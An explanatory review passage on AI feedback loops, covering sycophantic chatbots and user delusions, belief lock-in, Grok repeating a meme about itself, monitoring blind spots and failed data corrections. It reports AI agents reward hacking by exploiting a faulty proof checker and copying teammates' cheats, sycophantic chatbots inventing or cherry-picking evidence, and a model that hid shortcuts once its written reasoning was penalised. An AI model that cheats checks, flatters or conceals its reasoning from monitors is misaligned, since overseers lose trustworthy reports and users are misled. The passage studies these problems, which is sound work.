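A user's delusional message very strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but after about two turns the chatbot influenced the user more than the user influenced it. In total, the largest influence was the chatbot's effect on its own later messages. This fits how chatbots work, since they reread everything they have written in the conversation.

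When Mehta and colleagues removed the path from chatbot to user, their model fitted the logs much worse. This counts against the view that the chatbots only echoed what users already believed. It does not prove cause, because the method shows only that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's. Something outside the conversation, such as a night without sleep, could affect both. Exposing people to different chatbots to see who became deluded would be the decisive experiment, but the researchers considered it unethical.

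#### Could a careful user avoid the spiral?

Chandra and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational user who starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, and makes something up if necessary. The user doesn't know this and treats every report as honest.

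Simulated users almost never became 99% confident of the false claim within 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the 10,000 users reached that level of confidence. The rate rose significantly even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem but did not end it. The two pieces of evidence point in different directions 48% of the time, which lets the chatbot choose which one to report. If it always picks the one that agrees with the user, a user who has just stated the false claim receives supporting evidence 64% of the time, even though every report is true and only 40% of all the evidence supports that claim. Under the paper's assumptions, a user in an unlimited conversation with this chatbot has about a 15% chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the false claim, compared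 with about 0.8% with an impartial chatbot.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often it was. These users were misled much less often. Their risk was highest with moderately sycophantic chatbots, because they soon noticed constant flattery and stopped trusting it. A chatbot that presented true facts selectively was more dangerous to these users than one that made up false claims, probably because selection is harder to detect.

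The simulation shows that even a careful, rational user can spiral. It can't show how often real users do, because they also talk to friends, read other sources and start with firmer beliefs than 50/50.

#### Experiments with real users

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a similar idea on 557 people. Participants had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three are even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot their current guess and how confident they were, and the chatbot gave them another example. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will become more confident without getting any closer to the rule.

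| Examples the participant received | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Sequences chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| From a chatbot told to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| Sequences chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% |
| From GPT-5.1 with no special instructions | 5.9% |

People did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with the one that deliberately confirmed every guess, and both raised their confidence by a similar amount. The difference between 5.9% and 29.5% is too large to be due to chance. But some of it could come from dropouts, because 16% of those who received random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples confirmed their guess.

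Other experiments had similar results. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with one of two chatbots, and those using the less sycophantic one changed more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones. Batista and Griffiths describe an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated those conversations as better and were more willing to use that chatbot again, which matters if developers later train on such ratings.

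Unlike the chat logs, these experiments can establish cause. But they lasted minutes and concerned number puzzles or ordinary opinions, so they are weak evidence about people who come to believe, after months of conversation, that a chatbot is alive.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a loop like the one between a single person and a model also happens across whole populations. Models learn people's beliefs from data and repeat them to millions of users, who grow more confident in them. Developers then collect the users' beliefs again to train the next model. The researchers suggest that opinions would become less diverse and that some false beliefs would become almost impossible to correct.

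Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Every user makes private measurements. The AI combines the users' beliefs and reports the result, which each user treats as independent evidence even though it already contains the user's own belief. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. The group is certain to settle away from the truth if

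(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and certain to approach the truth otherwise. The left-hand side is a loop gain for confidence. When it is above 1, the confidence that people gain by hearing their own views repeated grows faster than the confidence they gain from new measurements, and early errors never wash out.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but whether it is weak depends on how the weights change with group size. If the AI gave each of 100 users a weight of one hundredth, averaging their confidence instead of adding it up, the gain would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI's confidence more than their own. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

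Next, the researchers used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to simulate 100 people. Each simulated person held an opinion on a topic from an online debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, they consulted an "authority", which was the same model given everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale.

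Language models may converge in this way even without talking to each other. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), groups of AI agents discussed their opinions for ten rounds, and the variance of those opinions fell by 70% to 86%, depending on who could talk to whom. But it also fell by 44% among agents that worked alone. Almost all of the solo agents' drop came between the first two rounds, while the groups' variance kept falling. Discussion therefore had an effect, but a simulation without solo agents would have overstated it.

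#### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had on a website offering free access to ChatGPT's models. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected those about morality, politics or religion, and measured their diversity by how closely related they were. If the hypothesis is right, diversity should fall over time, and faster after a new version of the model arrives, because the new version has learned from more recent human data.

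Results for the first prediction were mixed. Diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The evidence for the second prediction was stronger. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a new version. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, all six versions of the analysis showed a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

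The sudden changes are the strongest part of this evidence, because most other influences on what people write about change gradually. But the sudden changes could have other causes. If a new version handles some requests better and refuses others, users may change what they ask, which would alter the trend on the switching date even if the model had learned nothing from its users. People may also have moved certain tasks from one model to the other, which Qiu and colleagues think could explain part of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They write that they do not yet know why the drops occurred.

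The study also has no measurements from inside the training process. It gives evidence that what people typed changed at the times the hypothesis predicts, but it does not show that the new versions had absorbed narrower beliefs from users, or that the old versions had first narrowed those beliefs.

The more modest claim that AI makes people's work more alike has better support. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies, which found a small but statistically significant effect. The effect was stronger when the task was narrowly defined than when people could think freely.

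### Systems that read their own output

A loop can also distort a deployed model's behaviour without retraining it or changing the user. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pan and colleagues as an early account of this problem, known there as in-context reward hacking. The model keeps adjusting its output to do better on some objective, optimises for it too strongly and causes harmful side effects.

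Many newer systems are built to improve themselves in this way. They propose changes to their own instructions or code, test them and keep whatever scores best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) proves that such a system can report progress at every step while it gets worse. Suppose every proposed change lowers accuracy by one point, but the test is so small and noisy that in one round out of five some change looks like an improvement. The system accepts that change and records a gain, so its true accuracy falls by 0.2 points per round on average while its log shows only gains. Trying more changes per round worsens the problem, because one of them is more likely to score well by chance, while a larger test reduces it. The proof assumes new test questions each round, but developers usually reuse the same ones, and the paper's formula doesn't cover that case.

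Feeding selected outputs back to a model can also narrow its search. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) examined two systems that repeatedly prompt a model for an algorithm, including the best earlier attempts in each new prompt. In a test with a small model, Qwen3-8B, the systems stopped improving and did worse than the same model answering directly. According to the paper, when the task needs specialist knowledge, the earlier attempts pull the model towards similar ones.

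#### Grok finds a meme about itself

In July 2025, a web search publicly completed a loop of this kind. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that xAI blamed an outdated system prompt instruction, which had led Grok to mirror the tone of surrounding posts. Users turned the episode into a viral meme.

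Then xAI found that a newer version, Grok 4, was repeating it. The company explained in a statement, reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), that Grok has no surname, so when someone asked for one, it searched the internet and found the meme. Grok's earlier output had led people to make jokes, and those jokes became a source for its later output without any retraining on the meme.

xAI changed the system prompt again. Willison quotes the new instruction, under which Grok should not trust web pages or posts on X about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and should avoid searching for them. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the company also told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of "past Grok", Musk or xAI.

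This is a documented case in a real product, but it rests on xAI's own account, and the company did not say how many users had received the answer. The error was also unusually easy to spot. If a chatbot invents a date, somebody repeats it on a web page and the chatbot later cites that page, the mistake probably won't become a meme and will be harder to notice. xAI's fix covers only questions about Grok itself.

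### How cheating spreads among agents

Developers increasingly run many copies of a model as a team of agents that share files and build on one another's work. An error can spread through the shared files from one agent to the next. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a team that was set up to prove mathematical statements, not to study cheating. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs and saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so other agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. Soon the team had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

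In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming task with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

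Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of everyone's previous submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". With the model unchanged, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the opening round, 33% of the team agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone but received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record without the sentence.

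#### Why rejecting a cheat did not stop it

Labelling a cheat "rejected" in the record made agents less likely to copy it, but most still did, which suggests that they were not cheating only because the record made it look permitted. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so after Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

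Vaid suggests that an agent can learn from the record both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so the cheat was the only code in the record that passed, and an agent that finds it there learns how to pass even if it is marked as rejected.

An honest agent's warning in the team chat worked well if it came early. After reading it, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% cheated when the same warning came after the cheat had been recorded as accepted.

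The effect varied widely between models. An accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other tasks or other versions of Claude. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

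#### How far the habit travels

How often the agents cheated depended heavily on what they could still read. Agents that started with an empty record cheated 32% of the time. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat, then moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, cheated 70% of the time. When a new agent took on the second problem and could read only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39%, only slightly above the 32% baseline.

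Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. No submission carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour, and the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. The cheating did not carry over to the next problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

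All of these tasks had a test that no honest solution could pass, which gave the agents an unusually strong incentive to cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results show that exposure causes copying, but they don't measure how often a first cheat occurs in working teams of agents. The DeepMind case suggests that a first cheat can occur without anyone planting it.

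Agents also copy behaviour other than cheating. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) examines groups of identical models that can see one another's accumulated recommendations, a loop much like the popularity loop in a recommender system. It also mentions an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks of AI agents revised stories. The stories lost variety when all the participants were AI, while groups that included people kept a better balance between creativity and variety. Adding people may therefore slow this kind of loop, at least as long as they have not adopted the models' habits.

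### Which effects have returned to training data?

No study described here has followed one of these effects through a new training run and back to users. Glickman and Sharot came close, but stopped before training a new classifier on data from the people the first one had biased. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) identifies the same gap for writing and ideas. Controlled studies have found that AI makes people's output more alike, but they have not shown what happens when that output trains the next model. Qiu and colleagues' evidence is consistent with such a loop in ChatGPT, but does not trace any belief through it.

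There is some evidence that descriptions of one AI model's behaviour have reached another model through its training data. The blog post *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes a study whose researchers saw signs, in some of the evaluations, that earlier papers on AI misbehaviour had influenced their model.

There is no such evidence either way for delusional conversations or Grok's meme. xAI's instruction affects how Grok uses search results, but it does not remove the meme from the web, where developers may collect it as training text.

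Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters a training set would do lasting damage. Research that Vaid cites found that models which learn reward hacking during training can carry it over to unrelated tasks. Developers such as Meta already select high-scoring answers as examples for the next model, so they would also select a cheat if a faulty check gave it a high score.

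## Why does monitoring miss a loop?

Monitoring compares a system's output with a reference, such as the correct answer, last month's results or users' opinions. It can miss a feedback loop if the loop has also distorted the reference, or if no reference exists. Even with a sound reference, a team may overlook an error that grows slowly, affects only one group or concerns a trait nobody measures.

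### Test data and scores from the same loop

Suppose the developers of a photo-tagging model test each new version on 1,000 freshly collected photos. One version tags 80% of photos correctly. People tagged 600 of the test photos, all of them correctly, but the other 400 carry tags from the previous version, and the new version agrees with those 98% of the time. Its measured accuracy is 87%. A few versions later, true accuracy has fallen to 70%, but 800 of the test photos now carry machine-made tags, and measured accuracy is 92%. The developers see an improvement because the test increasingly measures agreement with the previous version.

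User ratings have the same weakness if developers also train on them, as OpenAI did before its live test of the flattering update. Scores from an AI judge, a second model that grades the first one's output, can mislead in other ways. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that both the clinical system and its judge can change after release. A hospital may update the system's instructions while the judge's developer updates the model behind the judge. A steady score could therefore mean that nothing has changed, or that the system got worse and the judge became more lenient.

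Having the judge re-score a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases can reveal a change in how it scores those cases, but not whether it is still reliable for the patients the hospital sees now. If the judge's scoring rules leave out some kind of harm, a high score does not show that the harm is absent.

Developers can also spoil a good monitor by training on it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26%, according to a passage from Google's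 safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, although the cheating probably got worse.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it to control what it measures.

### Ground truth that arrives late or never

Suppose a bank makes three-year loans and its model predicts that 8% of borrowers will default. In fact 12% will, but only a quarter of those defaults happen in the first year. If the bank checks the model after one year and counts every loan that hasn't yet defaulted as good, it finds a default rate of 3%. The model appears to overestimate defaults even though it underestimates them, and retraining it on these figures would make the error worse.

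*Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a system that forecasts drug sales, also warns that a forecast can look accurate because some sales records have not come in yet. The design therefore measures performance only when the figures are final.

Waiting for ground truth is harmful in a loop because the error keeps growing in the meantime. In the simple model of gain and correction, with a loop gain of 1.2 and no correction, the error reaches 26 after ten rounds. A team that receives the ground truth six rounds late would at that point see the error from round four, which was 5.4.

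In other cases the ground truth never arrives. No amount of waiting will tell the bank whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

### Why unlabelled data cannot fill the gap

Teams without ground truth often watch the system's inputs and outputs instead. This can reveal that something has changed, but not whether the system has become less accurate. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even complete knowledge of the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data is not enough to work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new data. That also requires assumptions about how the world has changed, and they must be strong enough to determine the new relation between inputs and correct answers.

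In a hypothetical example, a hospital tests a model on 100 patients, 50 ill and 50 healthy. Among the ill patients, 45 have a warning sign, as do 15 of the healthy ones. The model flags everyone with the sign as ill and classifies 80 of the 100 patients correctly. Later, only 36 of 100 new patients have the sign, and nobody yet knows who is ill.

One explanation is that the disease has become rarer, while the sign is as common as before among the ill and among the healthy. Then 10 of the new patients are ill, and the model is correct for 72 of the new patients. Another is that the sign has become rarer, but 75% of patients with it and 12.5% of patients without it are ill, as before. Then the model is correct for 83. Both explanations fit the new data perfectly, and the hospital cannot tell which is true without diagnosing some of the new patients.

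Garg and colleagues still found a useful method for estimating accuracy. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled test cases above it equals the model's accuracy, then uses the share of new cases above that threshold as the estimate. On several image and language datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as earlier methods'. But like every such method, it has to fail for some kinds of change. If a loop made a model more confident in its mistakes, the estimated accuracy would go up.

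More recent work has not solved this problem. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied such estimates under strong assumptions about the source of the change. They often assume that the mix of cases has changed but the relation between inputs and outcomes has not. An outcome loop breaks that assumption, because the bank's higher interest rate makes the same borrower more likely to default.

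### When staff act on the warnings

Hospitals learn what happens to their patients, but a model that works well can distort its own test results by changing those outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) discusses an alert system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system estimates a patient's chance of going into septic shock under standard care. Earlier studies had found that the alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and reduced deaths in hospital.

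As with the prevented readmissions, successful treatment makes correct alerts look like false alarms. If the share of flagged patients who go into shock falls from 10% to 5%, the hospital can't tell from this figure whether the model has got worse or treatment has improved.

Checking the model only on patients who did not get the extra treatment can give misleading results. Clinicians mostly treat the patients with the highest predicted risk, so the untreated patients are mainly low-risk. The model's overall accuracy in this group would also change whenever clinicians changed whom they treat, even if the model stayed the same. According to Feng and colleagues, this can cause too many false alarms about the model, long delays in detecting real problems, or both.

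One proposal is to track how often untreated patients at each level of predicted risk have the bad outcome. This works if clinicians' treatment choices for patients with the same prediction depend only on recorded facts that the analysis takes into account. It can also work when clinicians use unrecorded information, as long as this distorts the figures by a constant amount.

Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain score would go into shock under standard care. Clinicians recognise and treat many of the sicker ones, so the rate among the untreated is only 20%. If the true risk at that score rises to 40% and the gap stays at 10 points, the untreated rate rises to 30% and monitoring can detect the change. But clinicians who notice that the score has become unreliable may rely more on their own judgement. If they then pick out the sicker patients more successfully, the gap could widen to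 20 points, and the untreated rate would stay at 20%. Feng and colleagues simulated a case in which a change in clinicians' choices coincided with the model's decline and hid it. The method's power to detect the decline dropped by 30%, though they consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

#### Trust and retraining can delay the alarm

Simulations by Feng and colleagues also suggest that a hospital is slowest to find errors in the predictions its staff trust and act on most. At the highest level of trust they simulated, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. This made little difference to detection time when the model had become unreliable for both low-risk and high-risk patients. When the problem was concentrated among high-risk patients, it took much longer to detect, because hardly any of them remained untreated.

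Retraining also delayed the alarm. After a large change in patients' risks, the median alarm came 80 observations later if the model kept retraining. After a smaller change, the alarm went off in fewer than half of the simulations. Feng and colleagues see this as mostly good, because retraining had often brought the predictions back into line with the outcomes before the alarm went off.

An alarm that compares predictions with outcomes is reasonable when the world has changed by itself. In a loop, the two may also agree because the outcomes have moved towards the predictions. The alarm would then not go off, even for the bank whose own interest rates caused half of its defaults.

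These results come from simulations. Feng and colleagues also applied their method to real hospital records, where it raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic about a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The method can therefore detect a model's decline in real data, but this decline did not come from a feedback loop.

### Slow growth and a moving baseline

An alarm compares the latest figure with an earlier one, called the baseline. Many loops change a system gradually, and if the baseline moves along with the system, the alarm can miss the change completely.

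Suppose a system's error rate starts at 5% and grows by 3% of itself every month. One alarm goes off if the rate is at least 10% higher than in the previous month. Another goes off if the rate is at least 10% higher than at the start, so at 5.5% or above.

| Month | Error rate | Rise since previous month | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | – | – |
| 3 | 5.5% (5.46%) | 3% | 9% |
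| 4 | 5.6% | 3% | 13% |
| 12 | 7.1% | 3% | 43% |
| 24 | 10.2% | 3% | 103% |

The fixed-baseline alarm goes off in month four, but the month-on-month alarm never goes off, even though the error rate passes 10% after two years.

A more sensitive month-on-month alarm would not solve the problem, because the team estimates the error rate from a sample and the estimate varies by chance. Suppose the team checks 10,000 randomly chosen cases a month. An alarm set at a 3% rise would go off in about three months out of ten even if the true error rate stayed at 5%, so the team would soon learn to ignore it.

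A baseline can also move unintentionally. If the team releases a new version every three months and resets the baseline each time, the error rate grows by only 9% between resets. The alarm doesn't go off, and each version looks about as good as the last.

*Phorecaster365* sets no universal threshold for drift, because the right one depends on how much the data normally vary, how quickly they arrive and how serious a failure would be. A drawback of fixed baselines is that they also set off alarms when the world has changed for reasons unrelated to the system.

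### Averages that hide one group

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that a model's average performance can hide a decline for some patients. A small group hardly affects the average, just as rare cases hardly affect a test result. If the error rate doubled from 10% to 20% for 2% of users and stayed at 5% for everyone else, neither alarm in the previous example would go off.

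A loop can even improve the average error rate by driving people away. Suppose a voice assistant has 100 users. It makes errors 5% of the time for the 80 who are native speakers and 20% of the time for the 20 who have foreign accents. If everyone uses it equally often, the average error rate is 8%. Half of the users with accents then give up, and the next version, trained on fewer of their recordings, makes errors 25% of the time for those who remain. The average falls to 7.2%, so the company would record progress even though the assistant had not improved for anyone.

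Checking every group separately brings a different problem, because estimates become very noisy in small groups, such as older women from one ethnic minority (Ferrara, 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*). Auditors who apply the same fixed threshold to every group therefore get false alarms in small groups and miss real differences in large ones.

Suppose a team checks 20 cases a month from each of 50 small groups, and the true error rate is 10% in all of them. The team should expect to find an average of two errors per group. But in a typical month, six or seven groups will have at least four errors by chance, as though their error rate had doubled. A real doubling in one group would therefore be hard to spot. Ferrara's method calculates the smallest difference that an audit could detect in a group of a given size. An audit that finds no problem is not evidence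 that smaller differences are absent.

### Traits that nobody measures

A monitor covers only what somebody decided to measure. OpenAI's launch checks had no test for sycophancy, and its check for verbal tics included mentions of goblins only because a researcher happened to notice them. Developers can't list every habit a model might pick up, and a loop may amplify one that seemed too trivial to track.

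People also tend to measure whatever is easiest to record. Participants in workshops on monitoring named this "streetlight effect" as a major challenge, according to Rao and colleagues' report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company can count clicks, ratings and response times, but it cannot tell from its logs whether its users' beliefs have become less accurate. Glickman and Sharot could measure how a biased classifier changed people's judgement because they had tested those people beforehand and knew the correct answers. A company that starts measuring only after launch has no such baseline.

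### What practitioners report

Rao and colleagues' report, NIST AI 800-4, came out in March 2026 and gives a broader picture of the difficulties. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees from government, industry, universities and civil society, and reviewed 87 papers. They then sorted the comments and findings into six categories of monitoring. Some of the gaps they list make loops harder to detect:

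| Category | Main question | Gaps that bear on feedback loops |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting drift, choosing baselines, missing ground truth, long-term tracking |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little research on human–AI feedback loops or on how users change |
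| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Models that may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | None specific to loops |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm spread so thinly that no single incident reveals it |

The report records what practitioners and researchers consider difficult. It does not measure how often monitoring fails, or which of these gaps causes the most failures. It focuses on generative AI, so it applies less directly to other systems, such as lending models.

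Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which suggests to Rao and colleagues that researchers have neglected these factors. One attendee called the feedback loop between people and AI systems something "we're not thinking about enough". Another asked how to document the ways a system changes its users' behaviour. Asking users is not an easy solution, since attendees expected most to ignore pop-up surveys and only the unhappy ones to respond.

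Several attendees said that thorough monitoring is expensive, and some thought companies avoid it for that reason. A slow loop has to be tracked over a long period, which requires extra records. Human reviewers may not keep up as a product gains users, and one attendee complained that approval for a field study can take months. Customers may also be unwilling to pay for monitoring, and companies that release products quickly have a competitive advantage.

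Even a company willing to pay may lack the information it needs. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers don't know how people use their models unless the businesses that deploy them monitor that use and report it. Those businesses may have promised their customers privacy, or may see no advantage in reporting problems.

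## Why do data corrections fail?

Even when monitoring finds an error in the training data, the correction can fail in five ways. The source may keep producing the error, copies may survive elsewhere, a model that has already learned the error may keep it, a filter may miss the harmful part of the data, or the correction may do new damage.

### The source keeps the error

If a team cleans its dataset but doesn't fix the source of an error, the next collection brings the error back. In the earlier calculation, the error returned ten rounds after a complete clean-up. An error can also return because the correction comes too late, as when GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the reward that caused the goblins.

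Some sources keep publishing an error after officially correcting it. When the European Union finds a mistake in a law, it issues a corrigendum, a separate notice of what the text should say, and leaves the original publication unchanged. For example, the French text of a 2002 directive gave the minimum time for keeping certain records as one year instead of two.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) examined whether official corrections reach EurlexResources, a public collection of EU law used to train language models. Of 2,082 corrections that the search could test, 1,989 (95.5%) had not reached the dataset, which still contained the erroneous text. Gracia found no correction notices (corrigenda) among 337,204 of its documents. Many of the mistakes were trivial, but in a random sample of 100, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible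 authority or the scope of a rule. Excluding scope, the most debatable category, leaves 20. Of the 46 serious errors, 21 were in laws still in force in October 2026.

The EU's legal website links each law to its corrections, but this dataset contains only the laws as first published. It would therefore include their errors even if every law had been copied perfectly.

The 95.5% figure has some weaknesses. Gracia's search rule failed its first accuracy check and passed a second only after a revision. An AI model did all the reading and classifying, and the only human reviewer, a law student, saw just a few examples. Gracia also co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool. But the full data are public, and 95.5% is so high that most of the corrections would still be missing even if the method had a fairly large error.

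### Copies survive elsewhere

Correcting the source does not correct the copies other people have made. Gracia also searched FineWeb-2, a large public collection of web pages, for 1,764 French and Italian passages that the EU had corrected. At least 116 to 124 of them still appeared there uncorrected. In the higher count, 113 of the 124 confirmed copies were on websites the EU does not run, so those copies would stay online even if the EU corrected every page of its own.

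Retracted papers also remain in training data. Gracia looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, and estimated that it contained about 12,200 of them. For 79% of these, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Not all retracted papers contain false results, since journals also retract papers for reasons such as plagiarism or duplicate publication.

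Researchers also keep building on retracted papers. In a separate random sample of 397 retracted papers, 53% were cited by work published a year or more after the retraction. Researchers may cite a retracted paper to warn others about it, but none of the 24 citations that Gracia confirmed by reading mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted results. These citations are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show how a retracted result can enter new papers that haven't been retracted.

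#### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" describes a technique that doesn't exist, yet it has survived several attempts at correction. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traced it to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The pages had multiple columns, and the digitised text joined "vegetative" from one column to "electron" from another. According to Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term*, Retraction Watch reported in February 2025 that the phrase may have come from a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls.

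The phrase reappeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently because of an unrelated mistake. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so a translator or translation program could easily confuse them.

The phrase became more common in the 2020s. Snoswell and colleagues suspected that language models were responsible, so they gave several models snippets of the original papers to continue. Two early models, GPT-2 and BERT, did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 consistently did, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. From what is known about the models' training data, the researchers concluded that GPT-3 had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, the public web archive. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it.

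The test shows that the models had learned the phrase, but not that they wrote it into the later papers. A model that had memorised the faulty scan would continue a snippet of it with the same words. AI-assisted writing could plausibly explain the rise, and so could more translation errors.

Some publishers retracted papers containing the phrase, others defended them, and Elsevier tried to justify the term before issuing a correction. Developers could delete every document that contains the phrase, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also remove articles like theirs, which explain that it is nonsense. It would also leave in similar phrases that nobody has noticed.

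#### Machine-translated Wikipedia articles

Volunteer editors have described a similar cycle in Wikipedia's editions in small languages. People who don't speak a language use a translation program to write articles in it, and few readers can correct the articles. Wikipedia may be one of the largest collections of text in that language, so developers use it to train translation systems, and new systems can learn the mistakes of earlier ones. Google's researchers feared this kind of loop when they began watermarking their translations.

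A watermark helps a developer recognise its own output, but not translations from other companies' systems or from its own earlier systems that had no watermark. Someone fluent in the language would have to check those translated articles, and a shortage of such people allowed the errors to stay online.

### Trained models keep what they learned

Deleting a document from a dataset does not change a model that has already trained on it. During training, each example slightly adjusts many of the numbers inside the model, and the finished model runs without the dataset. Each number reflects many documents, so a fact has no entry of its own that developers could find and delete, as they could in a database.

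The surest remedy is to train a new model from scratch without the document. For a large model this is very expensive, and it works only if the developers also find every copy and paraphrase. Unlearning methods try to get the same result with much less training. In one common approach, developers choose some text that the model should forget and some that it should keep, then continue training to make this quantity as small as possible:

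error on the text to keep − λ × error on the text to forget

The minus sign means that the model's score improves as it gets worse at the text it is meant to forget, and λ sets how much this counts. If λ is too small, the model still produces the unwanted text. If λ is too large, the model also loses related knowledge, because both depend on the same weights.

Unlearning can also hide information without removing it. Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material by briefly fine-tuning a model on related text. In some cases, rounding the model's weights, as developers often do to save memory, was enough. Rounding adds no information, so the material must still have been in the model. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding largely reversed the change.

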